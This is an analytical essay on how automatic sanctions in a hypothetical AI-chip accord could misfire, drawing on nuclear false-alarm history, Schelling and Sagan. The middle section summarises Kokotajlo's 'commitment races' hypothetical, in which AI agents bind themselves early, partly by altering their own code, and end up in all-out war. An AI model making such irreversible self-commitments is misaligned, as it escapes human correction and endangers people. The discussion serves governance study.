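When two sides decide deliberately, their fears of a surprise attack need not feed on each other. In one example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once they each get 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is still worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose. If either side's chance of an irrational attack rises above 50%, both attack. Below that level, worrying about the other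 side's worries adds nothing to the danger.

When each side relies on an imperfect warning system, each side's fear increases the other's. A side that feels threatened makes its system more sensitive, which helps it catch real attacks but also makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. This puts the other side in more danger, so it makes its own system more sensitive too.

Two automatic sanctions could raise each other's risk of being triggered by mistake. Suppose Arland and Belmark each have a rule that cuts off trade at signs of a cyberattack. On its own, each rule has a 2% yearly chance of firing by mistake, but each government's precautions raise its own rule's chance by half of the other rule's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%. They would settle at 20% if each government added nine-tenths of the other's chance, and would keep rising if each added all of it.

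Schelling showed that both sides could gain by agreeing to make their systems less sensitive, but he saw that such a deal would be hard to enforce because neither side can easily observe how much evidence the other requires before acting. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system. Belmark might likewise gain by helping Arland trace cyberattacks accurately.

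Precautions can also look like preparations for an attack. In November 1983, some Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, was cover for a nuclear first strike, and Soviet forces went on alert, according to History News Network. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

Automatic systems can also come into conflict because their makers adopted them too hastily. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose only by expected consequences. Each wants to commit first so that the others will have to adapt to it, which pushes them to commit before they have learned much about each other. In a hypothetical example, two AI systems both resolve to punish bullying severely but define it differently, because they use different mathematical standards for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each judges the other's demands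 to be bullying, and they end up in all-out war.

The Accord could produce a milder version. Suppose Arland's law automatically ends AI services to any state that imposes "unjustified" sanctions, while the Accord treats ending those services as a further breach. After one false report, the four members close their markets, Arland's services stop, and a second set of penalties begins. No government has made a new decision, and under each side's law the other is the aggressor. Real laws against foreign sanctions, such as China's 2021 law, mostly leave officials to decide when to respond. The members could prevent this chain by agreeing that one sanction can never trigger another and that every national law must use the same inspectors' finding.

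Governments are less prone to commitment races than AI systems because they usually pass laws slowly and in public, which gives them time to notice a conflict. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, though he was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. A 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligent systems could avoid them, but its author then found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the solution could keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

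### False alarms of nuclear attack

The longest record of false triggers comes from systems that warn of nuclear attack. In Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, two US senators reviewed the American one. Over 18 months in 1979 and 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four led to a conference of more senior officials, and none was an attack. The table lists those four and a Soviet alarm from 1983:

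| Date | What the system indicated | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine | A radar picked up a falling rocket body |
| November 9, 1979 | A mass attack on the United States | Simulated data entered the live computers by mistake |
| March 15, 1980 | A possible threat from Soviet submarine missiles | Soviet troops were training, and one missile seemed to take an unusual path |
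| June 3, 1980 | Missiles from submarines and from Soviet territory | A computer chip failed |
| September 26, 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for launches |

An alarm could damage relations even if it led to no attack. In the November 1979 alarm, screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to President Carter afterwards and received a sharp reply.

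On June 3, 1980, American bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific after a false warning of a missile attack. Officers rejected the warning within minutes because satellites and radars showed nothing, the reported missile numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The warning equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

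Engineers then changed the software to recognize the error, but the change did not immediately catch the error when it recurred on June 6, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. They also changed the format of the test messages. A few years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from Congress's audit office, noted that false events were still occurring.

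Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But they also asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that came during the confusion. In the Accord, repeated false alarms could likewise make members slower to believe a real one.

In the 1983 case, the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. His judgment may have averted a disaster, but automatic threats are meant to remove that kind of discretion.

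In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used nuclear near-accidents to compare two theories of dangerous technology. One holds that well-run organizations can prevent serious accidents through backups, training and learning from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan expected the nuclear record to support the first theory but found more support for the second.

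One of his cases shows how a safeguard against false alarms could have caused one. The United States kept a bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack or a technical failure had cut off contact with the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it might have destroyed the base and looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

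Even the Soviet Union's partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, kept people in the chain. By most accounts, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the military command.
3. If it detected explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
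4. If they gave the order, rockets would take off and broadcast launch commands to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and rejected it. Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate later did not have to act on an uncertain warning. Schelling made much the same argument in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that could survive an attack, because they would not have to go off "when the lights start flashing."

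### How sanctions differ

Missile warnings leave little time for checking. After a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon, White House military aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. The Accord's members have eight months, and two weeks of checking would reduce a guilty Arland's loss of 0.5 by only about 0.03.

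Governments can lift sanctions, but they cannot undo all the harm. Arland's customers might not come back after a month of closed markets, and a chip that had blown its fuses would never work again. Enforcement built into chips or AI agents could also act within moments, so coalition members would have to build in a delay.

False accusations are worse than false missile warnings in that they can take longer to disprove. A false missile warning is disproved when no missile lands, but suspicion of a secret data center could last for years.

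### What each safeguard costs in credibility

The members can measure the cost of a safeguard by how much more Arland expects to lose from sanctions if it defects than if it complies. This difference must stay above 0.26. With the moderate trigger and no safeguards, it is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.05), or about 0.43. The assumptions about vetoes and checking below are again invented:

| Safeguard | Difference in expected loss | What it does about errors |
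|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | Nothing |
| Two independent sources must agree | 0.40 | Cuts false triggers from 5% a year to 0.25% |
| Two-week delay | 0.42 | Leaves time to clear four out of five false alarms |
| Half-strength, reversible penalties for the first month | 0.42 | Limits Arland's loss to about 0.03 if the members find the error within the month |
| Full compensation for errors | 0.45 | Repays an innocent member |
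| Veto by a neutral expert who wrongly spares 5% of defectors | 0.42 | Stops four out of five false triggers |
| Veto by a reluctant government that spares half of defectors | 0.22 | Stops four out of five false triggers |

Requiring two sources has little downside, but how much it helps depends on how independent they are. If half of each source's false alarms had a shared cause, such as a forged document, both would give false alarms about a compliant member about 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as independent sources. In June 1980, two command posts received false warnings through the same faulty equipment. Officers could tell the warnings were false because the satellites and some of the radars also sent them data directly.

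A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to check the evidence. A delay of up to three months would leave the remaining penalties large enough to deter Arland, but Arland could stockpile chips in the meantime. The members could therefore suspend chip deliveries at once and use the two weeks to decide whether to close their markets. If the accusation proved false, they could deliver the withheld chips later.

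Compensation makes the threat more credible to Arland because it makes complying safer. But if the accusers had to pay, they would have a strong reason never to admit a mistake. A common fund would avoid this. Each member would pay in about 0.025 a year if every error lasted the full eight months, or about 0.003 if the inspectors corrected errors within a month. A panel separate from the inspectors should decide whether an error occurred, and compensation should not exceed the actual loss, so that nobody profits from a false accusation.

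A human veto is the riskiest safeguard because the person holding it may want to spare a real defector. If it were the only safeguard, Arland would still be deterred as long as the holder spared fewer than about 41% of defectors. If the members also adopted all the other safeguards, that figure would fall to about 27%, because each of them except compensation also weakens deterrence. The holder should therefore be a technical official from outside the five governments, with power to stop the penalties only if the data center does not exist or is smaller than the limit. Corvia could then object that the inspectors had made a mistake, but not that losing a customer would be expensive.
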